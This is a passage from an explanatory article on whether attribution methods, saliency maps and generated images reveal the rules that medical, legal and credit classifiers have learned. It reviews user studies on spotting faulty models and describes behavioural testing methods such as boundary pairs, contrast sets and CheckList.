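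DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from recognising COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside images, and some of the rest could have come from cues that work in both data sets. For example, they showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in images from either source. This makes the conclusion plausible, but they did not measure how much the COVID-19 classifiers relied on those two cues. Still, good results at a new hospital would not have been enough to show that a classifier recognised the disease, because some irrelevant cues can be detected in images from both sources.

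Experts may also disagree about which regions a model should use, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same saliency map. A 2024 study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, reports that its saliency maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, including the margins of the heart. However, DeGrave and colleagues count the outline of the heart among the regions that radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

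### Generated pictures of skin lesions

Heat maps are even less useful for photographs of moles. The mole is usually in the middle of the picture, and any sensible classifier will use that region. A dermatologist wants to know whether the mole's colour, its border or something else led the classifier to flag possible melanoma, and highlighting the mole doesn't show this.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking harmless lesions. They used a generative model to produce realistic variants of a photograph, some of which the classifier rated as more likely to be melanoma and some as less likely. Dermatologists then compared the variants and described the differences in medical terms. The researchers repeated this for many photographs to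 see which attributes tended to change along with the classifier's output.

Some of the attributes were ones that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were questionable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map might have highlighted the surrounding skin, but it could not have singled out colour balance, which, like the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, is a property of the whole picture.

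The generated images are therefore more informative than a heat map, because experts can use them to name the attribute and see whether it raises or lowers the output. This information was missing in the husky example, and a bar chart would have hidden it in the asthma case.

Generated images still do not fully reveal the classifier's rule. A generative model learns which attributes occur together, so if melanomas in its training photographs tend to be darker and also to lie on pinker skin, it may change both attributes even though the classifier responds to only one. Better image quality does not remove this ambiguity. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of generated retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones, but a convincing image can still differ from the original in several respects. Separating the effects of these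 differences requires an edit that changes only one attribute, like the swapped markers in the X-rays. Knowing that darker pigment raises the score also does not show how dark a lesion must be before the classifier labels it a melanoma, or whether the same darkness counts equally on pale and dark skin.

### A defence of explanation in health care

Some researchers think critics have drawn too broad a conclusion from such problems. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to seven criticisms, including the claim by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that explanations may help people assess a model in general but not an individual prediction.

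For images, Cinà and colleagues largely concede the point. If a map highlights an area where a doctor sees a kidney, she can't be sure that the model recognised the kidney rather than responding to something else. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on a study that compared saliency maps for chest X-rays with radiologists' judgments, told Harvard Catalyst that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

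Cinà and colleagues argue that health records are different because each input has a clear meaning. If an attribution highlights a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, a clinician knows what those are and may be able to consider whether the prediction makes sense. She may also notice that the model treats a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless, and decide not to trust the model about that patient.

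The asthma case supports them, because asthma was a single, clearly labelled input and a doctor could have recognised that its sign was wrong. But a doctor who understands each input may not be able to tell whether the model combines them correctly. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives an invented example of an explanation for a high predicted risk of kidney failure: 25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine, and so on. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The same level indicates worse kidney function in a frail woman of 80 than in a muscular man of 30, because she produces less of it. A model that ignored this difference could give her the list in Grote's example, and every item on it would look reasonable to her doctor.

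One use Cinà and colleagues propose for explanations is to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial, which only requires an attribution to reveal one serious fault. They don't claim that explanations can verify a model, and they insist that explanations are no substitute for testing and generally provide no evidence about causal effects.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes her as worried that explanations make doctors trust models too much, but in favour of using them to audit models for flaws and biases. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a clinician can use an explanation to check a model's output for an individual patient. Cinà and colleagues think that training and better design can make the clinician a useful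 check on the model. Experiments can test whether clinicians would notice a fault in practice.

### Race and the COMPAS score

Explanations of legal classifiers can also identify the wrong input. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them even after controlling for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that the fitted model need not use the same inputs as COMPAS. Race correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so a linear model that can't reproduce the true effect of age may use race to compensate.

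Rudin shows only that this analysis could not settle whether COMPAS ignores race. Her objection also does not address the separate complaint that the scores affect black and white defendants differently, which may be true whether or not race is an input.

Rudin also notes that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and that judges are supposed to consider it themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. They could learn it from a complete and accurate list of inputs, though the list wouldn't show how COMPAS combines them.

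### Passages from human rights cases

Many legal classifiers take text as input, so their features are words and an explanation is usually a set of highlighted passages. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a lawyer to judge such passages. Their classifier used documents from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the Court had found a violation. They trained and tested it on 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. It reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

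The researchers extracted passages with two methods. The first, MaRC, searches for a short selection of text that preserves the classifier's prediction on its own and weakens the prediction when removed. The second, ISR, runs several attribution methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

One legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. Five concerned the right to a fair trial, and five the right to respect for private and family life. The expert knew the outcome of each case and marked the passages that supported it. A second expert then saw only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR and the first expert, 30 sets in all. For each set, the second expert decided whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

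| Passages chosen by | Confidence preserved by the passages alone | F1 with the passages alone | F1 without the passages | Cases failing both legal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.54 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 7 of 10 |

The first column of numbers runs from 0, for a document with all its text hidden, to 1, for passages that preserve the classifier's full confidence in its prediction.

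The expert rejected most of the passages because they made no sense. Many were parts of dates, or fragments without a verb or a subject. MaRC selected more text in total than the first expert did (5,183 word pieces against 3,959), so a lack of text was not the reason. The first expert had chosen fewer, longer passages, which preserved the order of events.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of lawyers. The experiment does not quite show this, though it may be true. The passages could be poor because the classifier uses legally irrelevant cues, or because the extraction methods failed to find the cues it uses. The second explanation is a serious possibility for ISR, because removing its passages lowered the classifier's F1 score to 0.52, hardly further than removing randomly chosen ones did. MaRC's passages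 mattered more to the classifier, and the expert rejected fewer of them, although a difference of two cases in ten is too small to mean much.

Of the 25 fragments that ISR selected from the case *Malayevy v. Russia*, 14 contain a paragraph number. The classifier may have learned something from the numbering, which would be a fault like relying on the source tags in the horse pictures, or ISR may have happened to cut the text there. Deleting the paragraph numbers and running the classifier again would help to distinguish between these explanations, as swapping the markers did for the X-rays.

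The sample was also small. One person judged ten cases, and the researchers say expert time was too expensive for more. All ten cases ended in a violation, so the study includes no expert judgment of how the classifier handles cases without a violation.

Better extraction would make the passages readable, but it would not show how the classifier weighs them. The European Convention entitles people to a hearing within a reasonable time, and the Court judges whether a delay was reasonable from factors such as the complexity of the case and the conduct of the applicant and the authorities. If a method highlighted a clear sentence stating that the proceedings had lasted six years, a lawyer would agree that it was relevant. But a classifier that predicted a violation after any six-year delay could produce the same highlight as one that considered whether the applicant had caused most of the delay.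 Testing them on two cases that differed only in whether the applicant or the authorities were responsible would reveal the difference.

### What EU law requires people to be told

When a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

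The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. An Austrian court found that the company had not provided meaningful information, and in a dispute over enforcing that decision, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

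The Court ruled that the person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because few people could understand either. But a company can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation. The explanation is meant to enable people to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

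The Court did not rule on SHAP or lists of influential factors, so whether such a list would satisfy the judgment is a matter of interpretation. A bare list of the data used would probably fail because it omits the procedure and principles. Adding a percentage to each factor makes the list look more complete but may not give the person the information they need.

Suppose two lenders consider only whether an applicant has a steady income and whether she has a clean payment record. Half of the people in the baseline have each of these, independently of the other. The first lender requires both, and the second accepts either. An applicant who has neither receives the following explanations:

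| | Lender that requires both | Lender that accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, income | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| SHAP value, payment record | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Share of influence | 50% each | 50% each |
| Effect of finding a steady job | still refused | accepted |

The two explanations are identical when expressed as percentages. The raw scores differ, but the difference would probably mislead her, because the factors have more negative scores at the lender where she would need to change only one of them.

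The judgment suggests a better form of explanation, a counterfactual one. The Court said that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The first lender would then have to tell the applicant that a steady job alone would not have changed its decision, and the second that it would have. This explanation conveys the part of the rule that matters most to her.

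A list of factors could satisfy the judgment if the system is simple enough. Suppose a lender awards 30 points for a steady income and 20 for a clean record, and requires 40 points for a contract. The points and the threshold are the whole procedure, and a customer can work out from them what would have changed the result. It is less clear that a list of scores would satisfy the judgment for an opaque model, because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". An explanation taken from a simpler model that imitates the lender's model would be particularly hard to defend, for the reason Rudin gives about COMPAS.

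An explanation that satisfied the Court would not verify the lender's rule, because it only has to help one person understand and contest one decision. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The regulator or judge may therefore see a formula that the customer does not, and could compare the company's explanation with the model it describes.

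## Whether people who read attributions notice a wrong rule

An attribution can help verify a model's rule only when someone draws a conclusion from it. A person who has read a model's attributions may be able to predict its next output, state its rule, or notice that the rule is wrong, but having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having another. Someone may correctly say that a model grants the welfare benefit to women from age 65 but miss the mistake because she doesn't know that the statutory age is 60. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk can notice the mistake without being able to state the rest of the rule. An auditor needs to notice when a rule is wrong, but researchers often measure how well people predict a model's outputs, which is easier to score.

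### Predicting by adding up the bars

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted a classifier's outputs from five features, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Everyone who saw signed attributions settled on adding up the bars, or at least the longest ones. Participants who saw only unsigned scores used several strategies. Some looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine's feature values. One of them predicted the first wine type whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol.

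Adding up the bars works well for predicting a model's decisions from SHAP scores, because completeness makes the sum positive whenever the output is above average, whatever the rule is. The correct and swapped pension rules both have an average output of 0.375. For a woman of 62, the scores sum to 0.625 under the correct rule, which accepts her, and to −0.375 under the swapped rule, which refuses her. A reader who answers "accepted" for a positive sum and "refused" for a negative one will predict every decision of both models without learning anything about pensionable ages.

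Even people who have seen the rule itself may later misstate it. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), some participants who had studied a decision tree misremembered it. One compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

### Putting the rule into words

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which the attribution did not give away the answer. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree a series of jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes, though there was no AI. They had added a peak to every curve in one class and a valley to every curve in the other, at a random place among other peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked the part that decided the class but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve underneath.

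In one of four groups of participants, the heat map lay exactly over the decisive part of the curve, apart from some added noise. In the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped that part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | Participants | Mean accuracy without feedback | Stated the rule correctly |
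|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference between 14 and 17 is too small to mean anything, but the drop from 85% to 70% is clear. An accurate attribution therefore helps people find the rule. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants given a perfectly placed heat map could state a rule that depended on a single feature.

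In that group, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly. Twelve of them stated the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain the other eleven, since someone guessing gets 16 or more right only about six times in a thousand. They may have learned to recognise the shape under the heat map but been unable to describe it, which Baer and colleagues consider possible. They could also have believed a wrong rule that gives the right answer for most curves, just as the welfare networks scored 99% with two conditions missing, so a prediction test on ordinary cases can miss a wrong rule in both people and networks.

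Stating the rule did not guarantee good predictions either. Of the 17 people in the 85% group who stated it, nine scored below 16. Some of them may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place because the heat map was shifted. Baer and colleagues also mention that a brief reference to "peaks" could count as a correct statement without showing full understanding.

People judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heat maps.

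Baer and colleagues had no group without heat maps, so they cannot tell whether a badly placed map does harm or merely fails to help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on images that included such a group. People who trained with maps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less accurately than people who trained without maps.

Neither result shows whether readers notice that a rule is wrong. The simulated AI in the curve experiment was always right, and Baer and colleagues leave flawed rules to future work.

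### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing this in a randomised study that *JAMA* published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part in the online survey. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI output, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with a model's output, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A randomly chosen group of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the model's output.

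Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that the researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%. Adding the reported changes to this figure gives the following results:

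| | Without heat maps (231 clinicians) | With heat maps (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The biased models did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

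The researchers meant the fault to be obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected clinicians to notice it and disregard the model. A heat map over the collarbones makes it hard to assume that the network uses the same features a clinician would, an assumption that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned clinicians may make.

Diagnostic accuracy only indirectly measures whether clinicians noticed a wrong rule. Some clinicians may have seen that the heat map was odd and still let the model's estimate influence them. Others may not have known what an odd heat map implied, since nearly 67% of participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. The study also used written cases in a web survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession.

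Other studies have found that explanations help clinicians. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who worked with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

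These benefits concern wrong outputs, which differ from wrong rules. If a map highlights a rib, a radiologist can reject the model's claim that there is a lesion in the lung, which helps the patient. But she has not learned whether the model makes the same mistake in other patients, and a model with a wrong rule may consistently give her correct outputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* accepts this distinction, arguing that explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even if they cannot reliably reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue.

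### A cue that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge a whole model rather than a single output. About half had trained a machine-learning model. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on an artefact the researchers had planted in the training images. Half of the experiment's conditions included a warning about possible artefacts.

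Participants saw either no explanation or one produced by one of three methods. SmoothGrad, an attribution method, averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept, such as stripes, for which the user supplies example images. The third method ranks training images by their influence on the output. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
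|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only when users were warned. TCAV was the only method whose users gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. But TCAV can test for an artefact only if someone already suspects it and collects examples of it.

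The ratings favor attribution slightly more than this conclusion suggests. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, even without a warning, whereas people without explanations or a warning gave both models a 4. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for most users to reject the model. One-point differences may be weak evidence, though, because people who received a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one.

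Whether an attribution shows signed scores also affects what people notice. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small experiment in which people rated how far a hate-speech classifier relied on racial bias or stereotypes. They did better with unsigned scores than with signed scores from the same method. The sign may only have complicated the display, since a racial term should have no undue effect in either direction. In the pneumonia example, however, only the sign revealed the fault. Unsigned scores can therefore make it easier to notice a forbidden feature but harder to notice a permitted feature that counts in the wrong direction.

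### Would trained auditors do better?

Busy clinicians and online volunteers may be the wrong people to test. Participants in the curve experiment took a median of 12 minutes, and most of the clinicians in Jabbour's study did not know that a model could have the kind of fault being tested. A trained auditor would know about such faults, have days instead of minutes, and start with a hypothesis.

There is some evidence that people who read attributions notice a wrong rule. Most of Ribeiro and colleagues' graduate students mentioned snow after seeing LIME attributions, and DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find the X-ray markers. Both groups had some training in machine learning, and DeGrave's team also knew from an external test that something was wrong. However, training and knowing that something is wrong don't help equally.

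Time helps an auditor only if they spend it on maps that reveal the wrong rule. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that saliency maps have exposed visually apparent shortcuts in medical models, but that experts must review large sets of maps by hand to find them. Even such a review can miss a shortcut, as it did with the padding around the aeroplanes.

Medical expertise doesn't seem to be enough either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but this further gain was not significant. The neurosurgeons were diagnosing patients rather than auditing the model, so this is only weak evidence about auditors.

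Having a hypothesis is the most useful of the three advantages. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a visible artefact to compute attributions for images that contain it, and for the class it would favour. On such images, the attribution methods they tested highlighted a hospital tag when the model relied on it.

The attribution maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. The researchers measured how similar the maps of models that ignored the tag were to an ideal map that marked only the tag. These maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81, while two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. An auditor who expects to see the tag highlighted may therefore reject a model that doesn't use it.

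A hypothesis this specific makes an attribution easier to interpret but also less necessary, because anyone who has the hypothesis can add the tag to images and count how many decisions change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which of their models were faulty. They called a model faulty if adding the artefact moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the class it favoured, and sound if the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class.

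All of these planted faults involved cues the model should not have used. The three main experiments, by Baer, Jabbour, Adebayo and their colleagues, did not test whether people notice that a model combines *permitted* features wrongly. Even a skilled auditor cannot use attributions to distinguish two rules if their attributions are identical, and if the attributions differ, she has to know what the right scores would be. The closest evidence comes from Steging and colleagues, who knew both the statute and the test results but still could not see the distance fault in the SHAP chart of the network trained on 50,000 type A cases.

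## Testing the rule directly

An auditor who knows the statute can find the distance fault without an attribution. She can describe an applicant who meets the other five conditions, vary the distance and the patient type, and look at the model's decisions, as Bench-Capon did in 1993. This works for any model that returns answers, even if its internals are secret. Choosing the cases is the hard part, because the welfare benefit has about 52 billion possible applicants, and far more counting the noise features. The auditor therefore needs a small set of cases on which the rules the model may have learned give different answers.

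### A test suite for the welfare benefit

The auditor can start with a base applicant who meets all six conditions, such as the woman of 70 from the first example. She has paid all five contributions, has £1,000, has not left the country and lives 20 miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient. If the auditor changes only her age, condition 1 alone determines the correct decision. The most informative ages are 59 and 60, because the statute's threshold lies between them. Two cases that differ in only one feature and lie on either side of such a threshold form a *boundary pair*.

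Each row of this table is a boundary pair. The applicant is the same as the base applicant except for the details in the row.

| Condition | Correct decision: refuse | Correct decision: accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1, women | woman of 59 | woman of 60 |
| 1, men | man of 64 | man of 65 |
| 2 | three contributions | four contributions |
| 3 | not the patient's spouse | the patient's spouse |
| 4 | absent | not absent |
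| 5 | £3,000 | £2,999 |
| 6, in-patient | 50 miles | 49 miles |
| 6, out-patient | 49 miles | 50 miles |

A model passes a pair only if it gets both cases right. A model that accepts everyone gets half the cases right but passes no pair. Scoring by pairs therefore avoids the problem with the imputability set for Dutch tort law, where giving the same answer to every case scored well.

The eight pairs catch most of the faulty models from the first example. A model that sets the pensionable age for women at 45 accepts the woman of 59. A model that requires an in-patient *or* a short distance accepts the in-patient's spouse at 50 miles. A model that reverses the resources condition fails every row, because it refuses anyone with less than £3,000.

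However, the model that disregards absence when the patient is an out-patient passes all eight pairs. The suite tests absence only for the spouse of an in-patient, where the model applies the exception correctly. To catch the error, the auditor has to repeat the absence pair with a second base applicant, who lives 60 miles from a clinic that her husband attends as an out-patient. A boundary pair tests a condition only in combination with the base applicant's other details, so a suite with one base applicant can miss interactions between conditions.

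### Two applicants aged 62

The auditor can also start from a wrong rule that she suspects and look for a case on which it differs from the statute. The correct pension rule and the one with swapped ages produce the same chart of mean absolute SHAP values, but a woman and a man of 62 who meet the other conditions are enough to tell them apart:

| Pensionable age in the model | Woman of 62 | Man of 62 |
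|---|---|---|
| 60 for women, 65 for men | accepts | refuses |
| 65 for women, 60 for men | refuses | accepts |
| 60 for both | accepts | accepts |
| 65 for both | refuses | refuses |

The four rules give four different combinations of answers. The two cases don't establish the exact ages, since a model with limits of 61 and 64 would answer both the same way as the correct one. The pairs at 59 and 60 and at 64 and 65 do establish the ages if the model has a single age limit for each gender. Otherwise, a model could pass both pairs and still accept everyone under 20.

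The auditor can drop the assumption by trying every age from 0 to 100 for both genders, which takes 202 cases. Testing the other conditions just as thoroughly brings the total to 10,441, with 32 cases for the contributions, two each for marriage and absence, 10,001 for resources, and 202 for patient type and distance.

Suppose the model makes six separate checks, each using only the features of one condition, and accepts exactly the applicants who pass all six. These 10,441 cases then determine its decision for all 52 billion applicants, because the base applicant passes every check, so varying the features of one condition shows the result of that check alone. The tests do not establish that the model has this structure, and the model that ignores absence for out-patients lacks it. The auditor can look for such exceptions by also testing applicants who differ from the base applicant in several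 conditions at once.

### A three-step method

Steging and colleagues turned this kind of testing into a general method, which they compare to unit testing in software development, where a programmer checks one component of a program on inputs with known answers. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the trained model's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design a dedicated test set for each chosen element of the rule.
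3. Evaluate the model on these sets, comparing its outputs with the expected ones as well as measuring accuracy.

The developer can then repair the training data, as in the welfare experiment. Comparing outputs as well as accuracy shows, for instance, which age the model uses as the pensionable age.

The first step can discard the better model if the threshold is too strict, since the repaired networks scored slightly lower on the ordinary test. Steging and colleagues let the user set the threshold because the right value depends on the application.

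They also leave open how to construct the dedicated sets, which is the hardest part when the rule is less explicit than a statute. They hope to derive the sets from a formal description of the domain and of how often different cases occur. Language researchers have had to solve this problem without a written rule.

### Tests for language models, 2019 to 2021

People can usually tell what a sentence in their language means even if they cannot write down the rule they use, so they can supply the right answers for a test. The scores below are for models from 2019 to 2021 and do not show how current models perform, but the test designs are still useful.

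One approach starts from wrong rules that a model might have learned. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that predict whether one sentence implies another. They suspected these models of using three shortcuts, one of which is predicting that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second contains only words from the first. This shortcut often works, but it fails for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". They built a test set, HANS, with many sentence pairs for which the shortcuts give wrong answers. BERT, then one of the best language models, did very poorly on it. Such pairs, like the two applicants of 62, distinguish the intended rule from specific wrong rules. If a model passed, that would rule out the three shortcuts, but the model could still be using another that nobody had thought of.

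Another approach is to edit real cases until the right answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for ten language data sets. Researchers who knew each data set well made small changes to examples from its test set, such as rewriting a negative film review as a positive one. An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is *consistent* on the set if it gets all of them right. A boundary pair is the simplest contrast set. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the contrast sets.

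A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, did much worse. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but was consistent on only 17.3% of 150 contrast sets of this kind. Gardner and colleagues infer that it almost always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever followed the preposition. It had learned which verbs and nouns usually go with "with", and this worked well enough on ordinary sentences that the benchmark score did not reveal the fault.

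CheckList, a third approach, covers more kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented it four years after three of them had introduced LIME. It prompts developers to list the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and to write up to three types of test for each:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers.
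- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output.
- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive or negative failed many of these tests in November 2019. They failed on 90% to 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Replacing one place name with another changed 7% to 21% of their ratings of tweets about airlines. In a separate study, language specialists who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults. Somebody still has to think of each test, but a systematic list makes this easier.

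Researchers have since adapted CheckList to machine translation, hate speech and 12 diverse languages, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025). *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) applies CheckList to models that predict diagnoses and deaths from doctors' notes. The researchers varied the patient's age, gender and ethnicity in the note, changing every pronoun to match the gender. On an ordinary test of predicting deaths, the three models had areas under the ROC curve of 84.3%, 84.0% and 82.6%. A hospital could not tell from these similar scores whether the models treat a patient's age in the same way.

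Such a test shows how the prediction changes, but a doctor needs medical knowledge to judge whether it should. Age is a risk factor for many outcomes, and gender is one for some diseases, so a prediction that changes with either may be correct. The role of ethnicity in medical decisions is controversial.

### Knowing the facts and applying the rule

The tests so far show that a model gives a wrong answer, but not whether it misread the case or applied the wrong rule to it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2026) separates these two errors in language-model agents, which are programs that choose one action after another in pursuit of a goal. Most of the systems in the study were fast models that select the next action from a supplied list without writing out their reasoning. For comparison, the study also included GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers.

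The clearest evidence comes from 1,200 artificial situations, half in a simulated household and half in customer service. Each has four rules in a fixed order, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. A record of earlier events establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four of them determine which of nine actions is right, and the other four are distractors, each of which suggests a plausible but wrong action. A system that has the four relevant facts right but still chooses the wrong action has therefore failed to apply the rules.

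Li and colleagues asked each system about the relevant facts in separate questions. They then asked for the next action under four conditions: the record alone, the record with a summary of the relevant facts, the record with a summary of the distractors, and a list of all eight facts without the record. The table gives the percentage of correct actions for three of the fast systems.

| | Record alone | Record and relevant facts | Record and distractors | Facts alone |
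|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1 | 97.4 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 96.7 | 70.5 | 99.4 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 100.0 |

These systems could apply the rules almost perfectly to a list of facts, and they could extract the facts from the record, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. When JEV, Qwen3.8-27B and Cygnet chose the wrong action, they had answered every question about the relevant facts correctly in 97% to 100% of cases. OpenAI Decisions had done so in 232 of its 250 errors (93%).

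GPT-6.1, by contrast, chose the right action in 92.8% of cases from the record and in all cases from the list of facts. Only 26 of its 86 errors, or 30%, occurred when it had all the relevant facts right. Most of its errors therefore came from misreading the record, so the failure to apply known facts is not common to all language models.

The wrong actions also show what the systems did instead. In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a rule whose condition held and applied a later one whose condition also held. In another 103, it acted on a distractor, and in the remaining 23 it chose the default although a rule applied. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. The researchers could distinguish these errors because they had designed the situations so that different mistakes would lead to different actions.

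For the same reason, they could repair most of the errors. A short program that applied the rules to JEV's own answers about the facts chose the right action in 99.6% of the situations. This repair is possible only if somebody can write the rules down.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers about the facts do not prove that a system used those facts when it chose an action. Another of their experiments tests this more directly by editing one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy requires a different action. The original and edited records form a boundary pair for the policy. Four systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched comparisons they changed their action after a relevant edit in only 22% to 57% of cases, depending on the system.

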